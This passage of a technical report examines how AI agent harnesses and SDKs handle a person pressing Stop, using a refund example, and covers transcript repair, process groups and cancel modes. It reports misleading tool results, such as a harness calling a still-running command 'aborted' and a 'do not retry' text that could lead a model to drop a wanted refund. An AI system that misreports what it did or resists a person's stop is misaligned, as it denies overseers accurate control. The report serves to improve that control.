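The services also differ in how a person redirects an agent. With Anthropic, the client can send an interrupt and a new instruction together, and the agent starts its next turn with that instruction. In OpenAI's sessions, a message sent while the agent is working steers the current turn without ending it. If an application sends the word "stop" as an ordinary message, stopping depends on the model following that instruction. Google rejects a follow-up to an interaction still in progress, so a new instruction can't overlap with the old work. Its guide tells clients to wait until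 the interaction has completed, but doesn't specify whether they can continue from a cancelled one.

All three services keep the conversation after a stop. Anthropic also saves a checkpoint of the agent's sandbox, the isolated computer it works on, whenever a session goes idle. After an interrupt, the checkpoint can include a half-edited file, so the agent may need to check the files at the start of the next turn. The checkpoint doesn't cover anything outside the sandbox, such as a refund at a payment company.

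Deleting a session and stopping it are separate operations. OpenAI tells developers to cancel the turn if they want to keep the conversation, and notes that physical clean-up after a deletion may continue in the background. Google's delete request removes the record of an interaction, and later look-ups return a "not found" error. A developer who deletes an interaction to stop it quickly may lose the record needed to work out what the agent had already done.

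## Repairing the transcript when a tool call has no result

After a stop, a harness that stores its own transcript has to leave it in a form that the model's API will accept. If the stop comes at 4.0 s or 4.5 s in the refund example, the transcript ends with a tool call that has no result. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs both reject a request that continues from there, so the harness has to repair the transcript first. The API will accept some of the simplest repairs even though they give the model a false account of the refund.

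### Every tool call needs a result

When a Claude model makes tool calls, the next message has to include a result for every call. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the results come before any text in that message. A request with only two results for three calls is invalid. The rule also covers calls that the harness chose not to run. For each of these, the harness should return a result with `is_error` set to true and a short explanation. Anthropic's example begins "Not executed:".

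OpenAI tells developers that they must execute each function the model calls and return the result, which, read literally, doesn't allow for stopping a call. But the function runs in the developer's own program, where OpenAI can't see it, and the developer chooses the format of the result. If there is no real result, the harness can therefore return an explanation of why there isn't one.

Both APIs return an error when a tool result is missing. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* gives it as "`tool_use` ids were found without `tool_result` blocks immediately after". The same error appears if text comes before the results. OpenAI's version is "No tool output found for function call", followed by the call id. In *Need Help*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Iyer describes getting this error when typing a new message after a function call. The program had run the function but sent the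 result without the id of the earlier response it belonged to.

The APIs check that a result exists but not whether it is true. Anthropic makes the content of a result optional, so an empty result is valid. An empty stand-in result is a poor choice, however, because some harnesses fill in empty results automatically. Joshi's harness replaces them with text such as "(completed with no output)", which could make a refund look finished when the agent was stopped and the outcome is unknown.

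### Why the conversation stays broken

Suppose the person presses Stop at 4.5 s and then asks whether the refund went through. Without a repair, the transcript looks like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The task: refund $40 on order A-1001, then email the customer |
| 2 | The model's text announcing the refund, and the tool call `call_7` |
| 3 | The person's question about the refund |

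Entry 3 should have begun with a result for `call_7`, so the API rejects the request and the model never receives the question. The next request includes the same three entries and fails for the same reason. If the person types something else, the new text goes at the end and the result is still missing after entry 2.

Retrying the request doesn't help either. In *Anthropic pipeline errors*, a thread on voice-agent company Vapi's support forum, a customer's log shows the error on the second attempt at a request. The customer lists nine affected calls.

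The problem can also occur when the provider's servers store the transcript. In *“No tool output found for function call” when using previous_response_id*, a developer using GPT-5 reports that requests often fail even after the program has returned each result with the correct id. The developer suspects a timing fault in the stored conversation, but the cause is unclear.

A tool call can also go unanswered without anyone pressing Stop. *Invalid agent state leads to blocked call*, a thread on the forum of the voice-agent framework LiveKit, describes a caller who lost patience with a slow tool and asked another question before it returned. The agent never replied again. Another participant tried to reproduce the fault by adding a delay to a tool and interrupting it, but that agent recovered.

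LiveKit's standard connections to model providers use a function called `groupToolCalls` to remove unanswered tool calls from the request. The fault occurred because the developer who reported it had replaced that part of the framework with custom code, which left the calls in.

### Deleting the call

LiveKit's function is an example of the simplest repair, which is to delete the call. Here is the refund transcript before and after, if the harness deletes the whole reply that contained it:

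| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task | The task |
| 2 | The announcement and `call_7` | Deleted |
| 3 | The person's question | The person's question |

The API accepts the shortened transcript, but nothing in it shows that the refund tool started. The model will probably answer that there has been no refund yet, and then issue one. After a stop at 4.5 s, that sends the customer $80. The same repair is harmless after a stop at 3.65 s, because the tool had not started and the transcript matches what happened.

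A harness could instead delete only the call and keep the announcement. The model would then read its announcement of the refund with no call after it. It might make the call again, or assume the refund is done and go on to the email. In the second case, if the stop came at 3.65 s, the customer would receive a confirmation but no refund.

Editing part of a reply can also cause an error, because Anthropic's API rejects altered reasoning blocks. Deleting the whole reply avoids this error, but the reply may have contained other calls that finished. The harness must then either delete their results too, losing the record of completed work, or leave results that refer to calls no longer in the transcript.

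LiteLLM's *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* treats both calls without results and results without calls as faults. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different model providers, repairs both automatically when the developer turns on `modify_params`. This keeps the conversation going, but a gateway that receives only the messages can't determine whether a refund tool had started, so the harness is in a better position to make the repair.

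Deleting the tool call is especially risky in a case like LiveKit's, because the tool may still be running when the caller asks the next question. If the tool is issuing a refund, the model could start a second one before the first has finished.

### Saying that the call was cancelled

A harness can keep the call and add a stand-in result. *agent-sdk 0.9.2*, a library for building agents in the Rust programming language, includes a test of this repair. The test's tool reports that it has started and then waits forever without checking for a cancel signal, in imitation of a shell command that ignores one. When the test cancels the run, the library stops waiting for the tool and stores a stand-in result. With the refund's call id, it would go between entries 2 and 3 and look like this:

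```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_7",
  "content": "Cancelled by user"
}
```

The test checks that the call has exactly one result by the time the cancelled run ends. It then starts a second run, in which the user says "never mind" and asks for the time, and checks that the new request contains no unanswered tool call. This is a good test of the transcript's format, but the model's replies are scripted and the tool has no effect outside the program, so the test can't show what a real model would do after reading "Cancelled by user".

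After a stop at 4.5 s, the model would naturally take that text to mean that the customer has not been paid. It will tell the person so, and if the person asks for the refund again, the customer gets $80. The text can also cause the opposite mistake. If the person pressed Stop at 3.65 s only to correct something in the planned email, "Cancelled by user" suggests that they no longer want the refund, so the model may skip the refund and write the email.

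The library also records the stand-in result as a success, so only its text shows that anything went wrong. *Agentao* is stricter about the events it reports to the surrounding application, where a cancelled call must end with the status "cancelled" and not look like a success.

*agent-sdk* uses a different text for a crash: "Tool execution was interrupted by a crash. Please retry." Retrying is reasonable for a tool that reads a file, but retrying a refund could repeat a payment that may already have gone through. According to the comments in the test, the library can't distinguish a forced abort of the run from a crash, so this text could also appear when a person stops an agent that way.

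Crush, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, can label a crash as a cancellation. Hoxha's *fix: broken sessions when tool result missing* adds a check that runs before Crush stores a new user message. The check looks for tool calls whose id matches no tool result. If it finds one, it marks the whole reply that made the call as "Request cancelled", even if the reply's other calls finished. A comment in the code gives a crash as a possible cause of the missing result. The change does not add a tool result, so the next request is valid only if another part of Crush leaves out the call or supplies a result for it.

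When the harness knows that the tool never started, it can write a more precise result. After a stop at 3.65 s, a result in Anthropic's format could read "Not executed: the person stopped the run before the refund tool started." This is accurate and doesn't suggest that the person has decided against the refund.

### Saying that the outcome is unknown

After a stop at 4.0 s or 4.5 s, the harness knows only that the tool started. The repaired entry 3 could then begin like this, with the person's question after it:

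```json
[
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "call_7",
    "is_error": true,
    "content": "Outcome unknown. The refund tool started, but the run stopped before it returned. The refund may have gone through."
  },
  {
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Check order A-1001 for an existing refund before issuing another."
  }
]
```

This is accurate at both times and gives the model no reason to report the refund as made or cancelled. The clear next step is to look up the refund, or to ask the person if the model has no tool for that. A look-up made too early can miss a refund still in progress, and the model may then pay it twice unless the request carries an idempotency key.

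Anthropic recommends keeping the tool result to data and putting the developer's instructions in text after it. A tool may return a web page or a stranger's email, so Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as possibly coming from an untrusted third party. Claude may refuse to follow an instruction placed there or ask the user to confirm it.

This layout fails in one case, when the model's reply also contains a call to a tool that Anthropic runs, such as web search, and that call has not produced a result yet. Any text after the tool results then ends the model's turn too early, and the API returns an error about the unfinished call. The harness has to send the results alone and hold back the instruction and the person's question until the model has replied.

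The `is_error` field can only be true or false, and neither describes an unknown outcome. Leaving it out would suggest that the tool finished normally. Setting it to true may suggest that the refund failed, which may prompt the model to retry. Anthropic notes, for example, that Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections. True is probably the safer choice, as long as the result text makes clear that the refund may have gone through.

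The real result may still arrive after the harness has written the stand-in. In the refund example, this happens at 4.9 s, if the harness is still listening. If the harness has not yet sent another request to the model, it can replace the stand-in with the real result. Once it has sent the stand-in to the model, it is better to report the outcome in a new message, because a second result for `call_7` would break the pairing rule.

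A harness should also keep the warning in the transcript until the outcome is known. When a transcript nears the limit of what the model can read, some harnesses blank out old tool results, and Joshi warns that this can remove results that matter for later decisions. If "outcome unknown" disappears before anyone has checked the refund, the model again has no sign that the money may have moved.

### Refusing to continue until a person checks

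The most cautious repair leaves the gap in place for a while. The harness sends nothing to the model and accepts no new messages until a person has found out what happened. In the refund example, the person looks at the payment company's records and reports that the refund is there. The harness then adds the missing result between entries 2 and 3:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_7",
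  "content": "Refund of $40.00 issued. A person confirmed this after the run stopped."
}
```

The model can now go on to the email without repeating the refund. If the person finds no refund, the result should record that instead, and the model can issue one. This works only if the person waits long enough for a slow refund to appear, and the same is true when the model checks.

Joshi accepts this approach as an alternative to an "outcome unknown" result, and reports that other harnesses use a weaker form, in which the person only has to acknowledge that a turn was lost. That acknowledgement doesn't establish whether the customer has the money, so the stand-in result still has to describe the outcome as unknown.

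The drawback is delay. If a scheduled agent stops halfway through a refund at night, the conversation stays blocked until someone looks at it in the morning. That delay is reasonable for a payment, but not for a file read, which the model can safely repeat.

### Should the result tell the model not to retry?

*Agentao* and Joshi appear to disagree about what to tell the model after a cancelled call. *Agentao*, published in August 2026, turns both denied and cancelled calls into results that tell the model not to attempt the denied action by other means, so that it doesn't work around a policy decision. For example, if the harness blocks a $40 refund, the model shouldn't send two $20 refunds instead.

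In November 2026, Joshi listed a very similar message as a fault. When a person presses Stop while a request for approval is still on the screen, the harness sends the model "denied, do not retry", although nobody denied the request. In the refund example, the person may have wanted to change the email and still expect the customer to be paid. A model that receives this message is likely to drop the refund, and may object if the person asks for it later. Joshi would instead tell the model that the call did not run, that nobody refused it, and that the model may ask again.

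The same mistake can happen when the harness shuts down. According to Joshi, a closing program may answer an open approval request with "cancel", which the model later reads as a refusal. When Joshi tested restarting the harness with a request still open, the model received the wrong text.

Joshi and *Agentao* disagree less than they seem to, because both would use firm wording after a real refusal. Joshi recommends that such a result name who refused, state that the action did not happen and, where a fixed rule blocked it, forbid workarounds. *Agentao*'s published algorithm sends the message for a cancelled call when a person declines to confirm the call, so "Do not retry" makes sense there.

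However, *Agentao* also uses "cancel" for stopping a whole turn or a running tool, and describes the same treatment for all cancelled calls. A developer who followed that description could tell the model that a refund was forbidden when someone had only pressed Stop. Joshi's approach is better on this point. The harness already knows whether the person pressed Deny or Stop, so using a separate text for each takes almost no extra work.

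Neither source measures how much the wording changes what models do after a stop. *Agentao* includes no quantitative evaluation, and Joshi leaves open whether models try a refused action again in another form. Joshi did run a small test on a different habit, a model that wrote its closing message twice:

| Version | Runs with a duplicate closing message |
|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 10 |
| Prompt tells the model not to repeat itself | 5 of 10 |
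| Same prompt, and a reworded tool result | 4 of 10 |
| Harness removes the duplicate from the display | 0 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to rank the first three versions, but they show that neither change of wording eliminated the behavior. If a second refund would be costly, the code that runs the tool should block it, however the stand-in result is worded.

### What the harness has to record

Under Joshi's rule, every tool call gets exactly one result, matched by its id and stored in the order of the calls. The harness writes each result as soon as the tool finishes, so a crash after the second of three calls doesn't lose the first two results. The harness passed a test of nine scripted situations, which is good evidence for the basic mechanism, but a call can end in 21 different ways, and not all of them have their own test.

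Matching by id also works only if the ids are unique. Joshi notes that a weak model may give two calls in one reply the same id, and that a retried reply may reuse the ids of the attempt it replaces. Code that searches for missing ids, as Crush's does, could then overlook an unanswered tool call because another call with the same id has a result.

After a crash, the harness needs a surviving record to choose between "not run" and "outcome unknown". Joshi's harness keeps a log of calls with side effects, and it also writes each result there before showing it to the person. In three trials, Joshi killed the harness during a 30-second command and then resumed the session. Each time, the log contained the call, and the model was told that the outcome was unknown and that it had to check. The harness passes each entry to the operating system but doesn't force it onto the disk, so the log survives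 a crash of the program but may not survive a power failure.

Joshi found that the harness did not meet two of the rules about truthful results. After a crash, it labels calls "outcome unknown" even if they never started. This is fairly harmless, because it leads to an unnecessary check rather than a second refund. A second log entry, written immediately before the tool starts, would fix the problem, because a call without that entry could not have started. For this to be reliable after a power failure, the harness would also have to force the entry onto the disk.

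The other fault is more serious. In all three trials, when Joshi stopped the harness during a running command, the result immediately read "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The harness had reported that the command had ended without first ending its process.

Joshi recommends separate texts for a call that did not run and one that did not finish, but the harness's own list of endings groups a call stopped before it started with a tool aborted partway. The model gets the same fixed sentence for both, and the person sees "Didn't run" in either case. After a stop at 4.5 s, that label would wrongly indicate that no refund had been attempted, when the customer already had the $40.

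## What the Stop button does in a coding agent: Crewroom

Crewroom, a desktop application that Joshi built and then tested, is the harness that reported a command as "aborted before completion" while it was still running. Stopping a coding agent is difficult because it does much of its work through shell commands, and each command can start other programs. Requests to stop are also common. One person's Crewroom logs contain 320 completed runs and 40 that the person stopped.

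Joshi's rule for a stop has five parts. The first three passed Crewroom's own test suite, but later trials showed that the other two were false.

| What should happen after a stop | Crewroom |
|---|---|
| No tool starts, and the harness sends no new request to the model | Held |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request | Held |
| Helper agents stop and report who stopped them | Held |
| The harness later tells the model only what is true | Failed |
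| The program runs its closing tasks and exits with the right code | Failed |

None of the rule's five parts requires a running command to end. Joshi allows either killing it or letting background work continue, provided the harness tells the model. A harness could therefore follow the whole rule while a command deletes files after the stop, which would be a late effect under Khan's standard. The rule's test is stricter because it also checks that no child process is still alive.

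### Why one check per step is not enough

In the refund example, checking once per step could let one tool run after the person presses Stop. More can run when a reply contains several tool calls. Suppose one reply contains calls to run the tests, delete an old folder and publish the code. If the person presses Stop during the tests, the harness still deletes the folder and publishes the code, because it doesn't check again until the next step starts.

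Checking for a stop before every tool start prevents this, as long as the harness checks again after any hook that runs before the tool. Hooks are programs that the person sets up in Crewroom to run at fixed points, such as before a tool starts. If the harness checks for a stop, runs a hook for five seconds and then starts the tool, it misses a stop that arrives during the hook.

A keystroke or an operating-system signal is a simple way to deliver a stop, but it doesn't carry a reason. Joshi's alternative is a structured message that names who requested the stop and goes ahead of other messages waiting for the harness. Without that priority, the agent could keep working until the harness reached the stop in the queue.

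### Retry timers, approval requests and helpers

A user may press Stop while the agent is waiting to retry a failed request, when there is nothing running to cancel. When a test server answered every request with an overload error, Crewroom sent 18 requests over about 260 s, in six bursts separated by waits. A person who pressed Stop during that time would probably do so during a wait. If the harness left the retry timer running, it would later send another request, and the reply could contain a new tool call. A harness that handles the stop as another failure may also switch to a backup model, which would restart the work.

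When a run stops, Crewroom withdraws any pending approval request and rejects later answers to it. Without this safeguard, if the agent asked for permission to delete a folder and the person pressed Stop without answering, clicking Allow later could still delete the folder.

The harness also has to match each answer to the right request. If it keeps only one slot for "the current request", a late click on Allow could approve a newer command the person has never seen. Giving every request its own id prevents this. Joshi reports seeing such ids in four other harnesses, but for Crewroom they are still only a written design.

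A helper is an agent started by another agent, its parent, for example to search the code while the parent edits it. Each helper has its own loop, model requests and commands, so the stop has to reach those too. Joshi's test starts two helpers, stops the parent, looks for surviving processes and checks that each helper's result includes who stopped it. In one known fault, a command that a helper started early keeps running after the stop.

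### Process groups

When an agent runs a project's tests, the harness typically starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner, and the test runner starts several more programs. On Linux and macOS, killing a parent process doesn't automatically kill its children, so if the harness kills only the shell, the tests can keep running unsupervised.

Process groups solve most of this problem. A process group is a set of processes that the operating system can signal together, and a new process joins its parent's group unless a program moves it to another. The harness can start each command in a new group and kill the whole group on a stop. A program that has moved to a different group will keep running. Killing the group also loses partial work.

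Separate groups let the harness kill some processes without killing others. If the agent started a local web server in an earlier run, the harness can end the current command and leave the server running.

Pressing Ctrl-C in a terminal normally sends an interrupt signal to every process in the terminal's foreground group. However, a command in a different group doesn't receive that signal, so the harness has to pass the stop request on to it.

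### The command that finished after the stop

Joshi tested Crewroom in one-shot mode, in which the program takes one prompt, prints a result and exits. A scripted provider, which replaces the model's server and sends prepared replies, sent a request to run a 30-second command with a side effect. Four seconds after the command started, the test sent Ctrl-C through a simulated terminal.

Crewroom immediately reported the command as aborted but let it finish, including its side effect. The program then exited after about 30 s with code 0, which means success. This happened in all three trials.

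The stop did reach the agent loop, since Crewroom sent no further requests to the model. In a separate trial, pressing Ctrl-C during a streamed reply ended the run at once. The fault was therefore limited to the running command and what the harness reported about it.

Both false reports could cause harm. A person who read "aborted" would have had about 26 seconds to kill the command by other means, but no reason to do so. The exit code matters when a script starts the agent. If the script publishes the source code whenever the agent returns 0, it would publish after an interrupted run. Programs that end because of Ctrl-C conventionally return 130, which the script would treat as a failure.

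Joshi does not give the cause. The command may have had its own process group, and the harness may have stopped waiting for its result without passing on the signal. Or the harness may have killed the shell but not its child processes. The delayed exit fits either explanation, because a program may wait until every process using its output channel has finished.

Killing Crewroom itself worked better than Ctrl-C. In Joshi's three crash trials, the command stopped when the harness crashed. But killing the harness isn't a reliable way to stop a command, since Joshi saw commands keep running after a crash in other harnesses.

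Timeouts had a similar fault. In one run, Crewroom reported that a command with a 3-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the run for 45 seconds. Of 88 one-shot runs of various kinds, 15 left processes running one second after the program exited. Joshi did not measure how long those processes lasted.

An exit can also go wrong in ways that show up only later. Some harnesses mark an interrupted session so they can resume it after a crash. If that marker survives a deliberate stop, the next start may continue the work that the person stopped. A one-shot run takes a lock to keep two copies of the program from writing to the same log. If something kills the run after it takes the lock but before it is ready to handle signals, the command keeps running and the lock remains.

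### Testing a stop in every phase

Joshi's test stops the agent in six phases:

- before a request goes out
- while the model's reply is streaming
- while an approval request is open
- during a slow hook
- while a tool is running
- during the wait before a retry

The scripted provider can hold a request open, so the test doesn't depend on pressing Stop at exactly the right moment. After each stop, the test looks for new tools, new model requests and surviving child processes. It also checks the result texts, the exit code and whether the closing hooks ran.

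The test repeats the approval and hook phases thirty times each, because a fault there may depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events the harness handles first. The chance that all thirty runs miss a fault is about 4% if it appears in one run out of ten, but 74% if it appears in one run out of a hundred. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

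The test counts requests by sequence number rather than by time, because a request and a stop can have the same millisecond timestamp. Timestamps wouldn't show which came first, and the test could report a violation that never happened.

Joshi's notes list scripted checks of result texts, exit codes and hooks, but none for surviving child processes. The one-shot trials used a real command and a simulated terminal, so they could reveal problems that the scripted checks had missed. They found a wrong result text and a wrong exit code.

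All of this evidence comes from Joshi, who tested their own product and wrote the checklist and the scoring rule. No second person scored the results. Crewroom is private and the test scripts are unpublished, so outsiders can't repeat the work. These limits weaken the three passes more than the two failures, because a developer has little reason to invent faults in their own product. One-shot mode has no approval requests, so the claim that Crewroom withdraws them rests only on Crewroom's own test suite. The Ctrl-C trials don't show whether the Stop button in Crewroom's window has the same fault.

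### Interrupting Codex and Claude Code

A command that keeps running after a stop isn't always a fault, because a developer may want to redirect the agent without shutting down a local web server. Two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, have separate controls for background work.

Until March 2026, pressing Ctrl+C or Esc in Codex ended the current run and any background shells. OpenAI then changed Codex so that an interrupt leaves background shells running, and users end them with a separate command, `/stop`. The developer who made the change, friel-openai, called the old behavior surprising for people who run local servers or programs that watch files. The change appears in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex code.

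Stopping everything in Codex can therefore take two actions. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes `/ps`, which lists the background terminals with a few lines of recent output, and `/stop`, which ends all of them. Someone who wants to stop the agent could misunderstand `/stop`, which OpenAI documents only for background terminals.

Developers who build their own applications on Codex also have to stop the current run and the background terminals separately. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the method `turn/interrupt` requests cancellation of the run, which then ends with the status `interrupted`. Another method, `thread/backgroundTerminals/clean`, ends the background terminals, but it is still experimental. If an application's Stop button calls only `turn/interrupt`, those terminals will keep running.

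When a run is interrupted, Codex can also clear a question the user hasn't answered, and it notifies the application so that the question can disappear from the screen. OpenAI doesn't specify which final status a command gets if the user interrupts the run while the command is waiting for approval. The documented statuses are `completed`, `failed` and `declined`. If it is `declined`, an application could show a refusal that the user never made. Mistral AI's coding agent denies a pending approval by design when the user presses Ctrl+C with an empty input box.

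It used to be easy to quit Codex by accident. *Exit and shutdown flow (tui)* (2026), a design note for its terminal interface, explains that Ctrl+C could close the interface immediately, although people also press it to cancel a command or dismiss a dialog. Some ways of quitting could also skip the cleanup that should run first. The redesign requires a second press to quit and runs the cleanup before exiting.

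In Claude Code, Esc stops the current reply or tool call and keeps the work done so far, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Ctrl+B moves a running command to the background, where it continues while the person gives the agent new instructions. Background helpers have their own shortcut, Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+K, which the person has to press twice within three seconds. Claude Code cleans up background commands when it exits.

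Neither company's guide to these controls specifies whether an interrupt kills a command's whole process group, or how long that takes. A developer can check by asking the agent to run this harmless command in the foreground:

```sh
sh -c 'sleep 30; touch finished.txt'; echo done
```

The command waits 30 seconds and then creates an empty file. If the developer interrupts it after a few seconds and the file still appears, the interrupt did not stop the command. The inner `sh` helps detect a harness that kills only the outer shell, because the inner shell can survive and create the file.

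### A command that one Antigravity user could not stop

Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, in *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, described a more basic failure in August 2026. The user was running Google's coding tool Antigravity on Linux with Gemini 3.6 Flash and found no working way to stop a shell command. Sending a message asking the agent to stop didn't help, because the interface queued it behind the running command with the warning "Executor has not processed the previous input yet".

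Someone replying on Google's forum accepted that manual interrupts were failing and advised closing and restarting the application to kill all of its processes or, if that didn't work, waiting for a 30-second timeout. This is one user's account, and the thread does not establish a cause or show how many people had the problem.

The reply next suggested deleting Antigravity's cache folder, including its saved record of the agent's actions. That might free a stuck agent, but it could also remove the best evidence of which commands had already run. Copying the folder first would keep that evidence.

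## Stopping at once or at the next safe point: Eino and the OpenAI Agents SDK

Some agent frameworks let developers choose when a stop takes effect. An immediate stop ends the run wherever it is and gives the person control back at once, but if a tool is running, the harness may have no record of what it did. A stop at a safe point waits for the model's reply or the running tools to finish. This avoids cutting anything off halfway, but the agent may do the thing the person wanted to prevent before it stops.

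Eino, a Go framework from ByteDance's CloudWeGo project, has one mode that stops an agent at once and two that wait for the next safe point. The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents in Python or JavaScript, and its Python version has one mode of each kind.

### Eino's three modes

CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes the modes as follows:

- `CancelImmediate` interrupts the agent without waiting, and is meant for emergencies.
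- `CancelAfterChatModel` waits for the current model call, so the reply is complete.
- `CancelAfterToolCalls` waits for all current tool calls, so their side effects are complete.

A developer can combine the two waiting modes, and Eino then stops at whichever safe point comes first. In the refund example, this works better than either mode alone. If the person presses Stop at 3.3 s, while the model is still writing the refund call, the run stops at 3.6 s, before the refund tool starts. If the person presses Stop at 4.0 s, after the tool has started, the run stops at 4.9 s with the tool's result in the transcript.

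`CancelAfterToolCalls` alone would probably not prevent the $40 refund if the person asked to stop at 3.3 s. No tool is running yet, so the next safe point of that kind should come only after the refund. Even the combined mode could miss a stop at 3.65 s, unless Eino checks again before starting the tool.

CloudWeGo's tutorial *Chapter 11* explains that an immediate stop cancels the current turn's context, which is Go's standard way of passing a stop signal to running code. A tool that never checks for that signal keeps running.

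By default, a cancel request affects only the main agent. If that agent uses another agent as a tool, the developer has to add `WithRecursive()` for the second agent to stop at its own safe points. Without it, a request to stop "after the tool calls" can wait until the second agent has finished everything it does, which might include several payments. CloudWeGo advises developers to leave the option out if they are unsure. That advice is questionable for a Stop button, since the person pressing it probably expects every agent to stop.

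### Time limits and the three answers

An agent may never reach a safe point if a tool or model call hangs, so CloudWeGo recommends always setting a time limit with the waiting modes. When the limit expires, Eino switches to an immediate stop. A five-second limit gives the refund tool ample time, since it needs only 1.2 s.

The caller can then wait for one of three answers:

| Answer | Meaning | In the refund example |
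|---|---|---|
| No error | The stop took effect as requested | After `CancelAfterToolCalls`, the refund's result is in the transcript; after `CancelImmediate` at 4.0 s, its outcome is unknown |
| `ErrCancelTimeout` | Eino reached no safe point in time and stopped immediately | If the refund tool was still running, the outcome is unknown |
| `ErrExecutionEnded` | The agent finished before the stop took effect | The customer has the money and the email |

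CloudWeGo's comment for the first answer is "Cancellation successful", which is true of the run but not necessarily of the refund.

The third answer lets the application report that the stop came too late. This answer is likely under `CancelAfterToolCalls` when someone presses Stop during the model's closing message, because no tool call follows. The cancel function also returns a boolean, `contributed`, which is false if the agent had already finished or an earlier cancel had taken effect.

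The part of the application that reads the agent's events receives a `CancelError`, which records the mode and whether the stop was escalated. CloudWeGo's *Eino V0.9 Migration Notes* tell developers not to treat this error as an ordinary failure. Otherwise, the application might retry the stopped task.

Eino's TurnLoop, which keeps an agent available between messages, has its own `Stop()` function. By default, `Stop()` waits for the current turn to finish. A turn in Eino is the same as a run, so the agent would still issue the refund and send the email. `WithGraceful()` makes it stop at the next safe point, and `WithImmediate()` makes it stop at once. The Abort button in CloudWeGo's tutorial uses `WithImmediate()`.

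A developer can call `Stop()` again to escalate. CloudWeGo's example tries a graceful stop first and an immediate one three seconds later. An application could also let the user escalate by pressing once for a graceful stop and again for an immediate one.

A new message can also interrupt the current turn and start another. The tutorial uses the after-tool-calls setting for this, because interrupting a running tool could leave things in an inconsistent state.

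### What Eino saves and what it runs again

Eino saves a checkpoint only if the developer has provided a place to store it and an id for it. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino ADK*, the checkpoint for an interrupted agent contains the original input, the conversation history and information about the interruption.

The risk is in what happens to an unfinished tool. CloudWeGo's *Eino* manual for interrupts and checkpoints covers this for graphs, the lower-level workflows from which developers can build agents. When a program interrupts a graph from outside, Eino normally waits for the current tasks to finish. If the developer has set a time limit and it expires, Eino forces the interrupt, saves the input of each unfinished task, and reruns those tasks on resume.

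If a cancelled agent behaves the same way, an immediate stop at 4.0 s could refund the customer twice. The first refund would go through at 4.2 s, but the checkpoint would have no record of it. On resume, Eino would run the refund tool again with the saved input, leaving the customer with $80. A stand-in result with an instruction to check before repeating the call would not help, because Eino would repeat the call before the model read it. The agent guide states only that a cancelled agent resumes from where it stopped, so a developer should test this with a harmless tool first.

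If the payment service accepts idempotency keys, sending one would make the repeat safe. The tool could use its call ID, which Eino makes available to it, as the key. The ID should be the same on the second attempt because Eino saves the input, but that is also worth testing.

TurnLoop resumes automatically. Each time it starts, it looks for a checkpoint with its id. If it finds one from the middle of a turn, it passes the application three lists: the messages it was working on, those still waiting, and any new ones. The application decides their order. The example in CloudWeGo's guide puts the interrupted messages first. If the person's new message is "don't issue the refund", an application that copies this example would continue the old work before the agent read that message.

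An old checkpoint can cause the same problem later. After finishing normally, TurnLoop tries to delete the checkpoint it loaded, but this works only if the developer's storage code supports deletion. Otherwise, that code has to remove old checkpoints itself.

The developer can instead skip the checkpoint and continue from the saved messages. After an immediate stop, these may end with a tool call that has no response. CloudWeGo's *v0.8.\*-adk middlewares* describes an optional Eino component, PatchToolCalls, that adds a placeholder for each missing response. For a payment that may have started, the placeholder should describe the outcome as unknown.

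### Two modes in the OpenAI Agents SDK

In the Python version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, calling `cancel()` on a streamed run stops it immediately unless the developer chooses the `after_turn` mode. The *Results* reference page, which includes the source code, shows how differently the two modes work internally.

The OpenAI Agents SDK's immediate mode cancels the run's background tasks, marks the run as complete and clears the event queue. Python delivers the cancellation to a task when it next pauses to wait for something. Tests of the SDK have found effects that occur after cancellation.

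The `after_turn` mode only sets a flag. The model finishes its reply, and the SDK then runs the tools the model called, saves the session (the stored conversation), records the token usage, and stops before the next request to the model.

OpenAI's *Running agents* defines one run as one turn of the application, but "turn" in `after_turn` means a single step. At 4.0 s, this mode therefore stops after the refund and before the email. A developer who took "turn" to mean the whole run would expect both to go out.

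Unlike Eino, the SDK has no mode that stops between the model's reply and its tool calls. If the person presses Stop at 3.3 s, `after_turn` lets the model finish writing the refund call and then runs it. Immediate mode is the better choice at that moment, because no tool has started. `cancel()` also has no time limit. To escalate as Eino does, a developer would have to call it with `after_turn`, wait a few seconds and call it again in immediate mode, which the code allows.

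OpenAI promises that the SDK will save the session properly only for `after_turn`. After an immediate stop at 4.0 s, the session might contain the refund call without a result, or nothing from that step. The harness should read the session back before it sends another request. It should add a stand-in result if the call is there, or a message that a refund may have gone through if the call is missing.

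The SDK marks a run as complete after an immediate stop, just as it does after a normal finish, and leaves the error field empty in both cases, so the application has to keep its own record that someone pressed Stop. The application also shouldn't rely on the event stream to learn which tools finished, because the events that the SDK discards may include a tool's result.

### Before an OpenAI run can continue

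In both modes, the application has to keep reading events until the stream ends. The SDK may still be saving the session after the last visible text, so an application that continues too early could load an incomplete conversation.

The application's next step depends on whether the person wants the same task to continue. Suppose an `after_turn` stop has left the refund's result at the end of the transcript. *Streaming*, the guide to the Python version, advises developers who manage the history themselves to run the last agent again with that history, without adding a user message right away. The model would then write the email. This is right if the person only wanted a pause, but if they stopped the run to correct the email, the application has to add the correction first, or the agent may send the wrong version.

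OpenAI's guide for the JavaScript version, also titled *Streaming*, describes stopping a run with an abort signal or by cancelling the stream's reader, but no after-turn option. The application then waits for `stream.completed`. Unlike the Python version, the JavaScript version has a `cancelled` field that becomes true after a stop.

To continue the same task in JavaScript, the application runs the agent again with `stream.state` and the same session. This keeps the step count correct and reuses any conversation id stored with OpenAI. The guide doesn't specify what happens to a tool that was running when the run stopped, so the harness has to find out whether the refund went through before resuming.

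### The refund, stopped at 4.0 seconds

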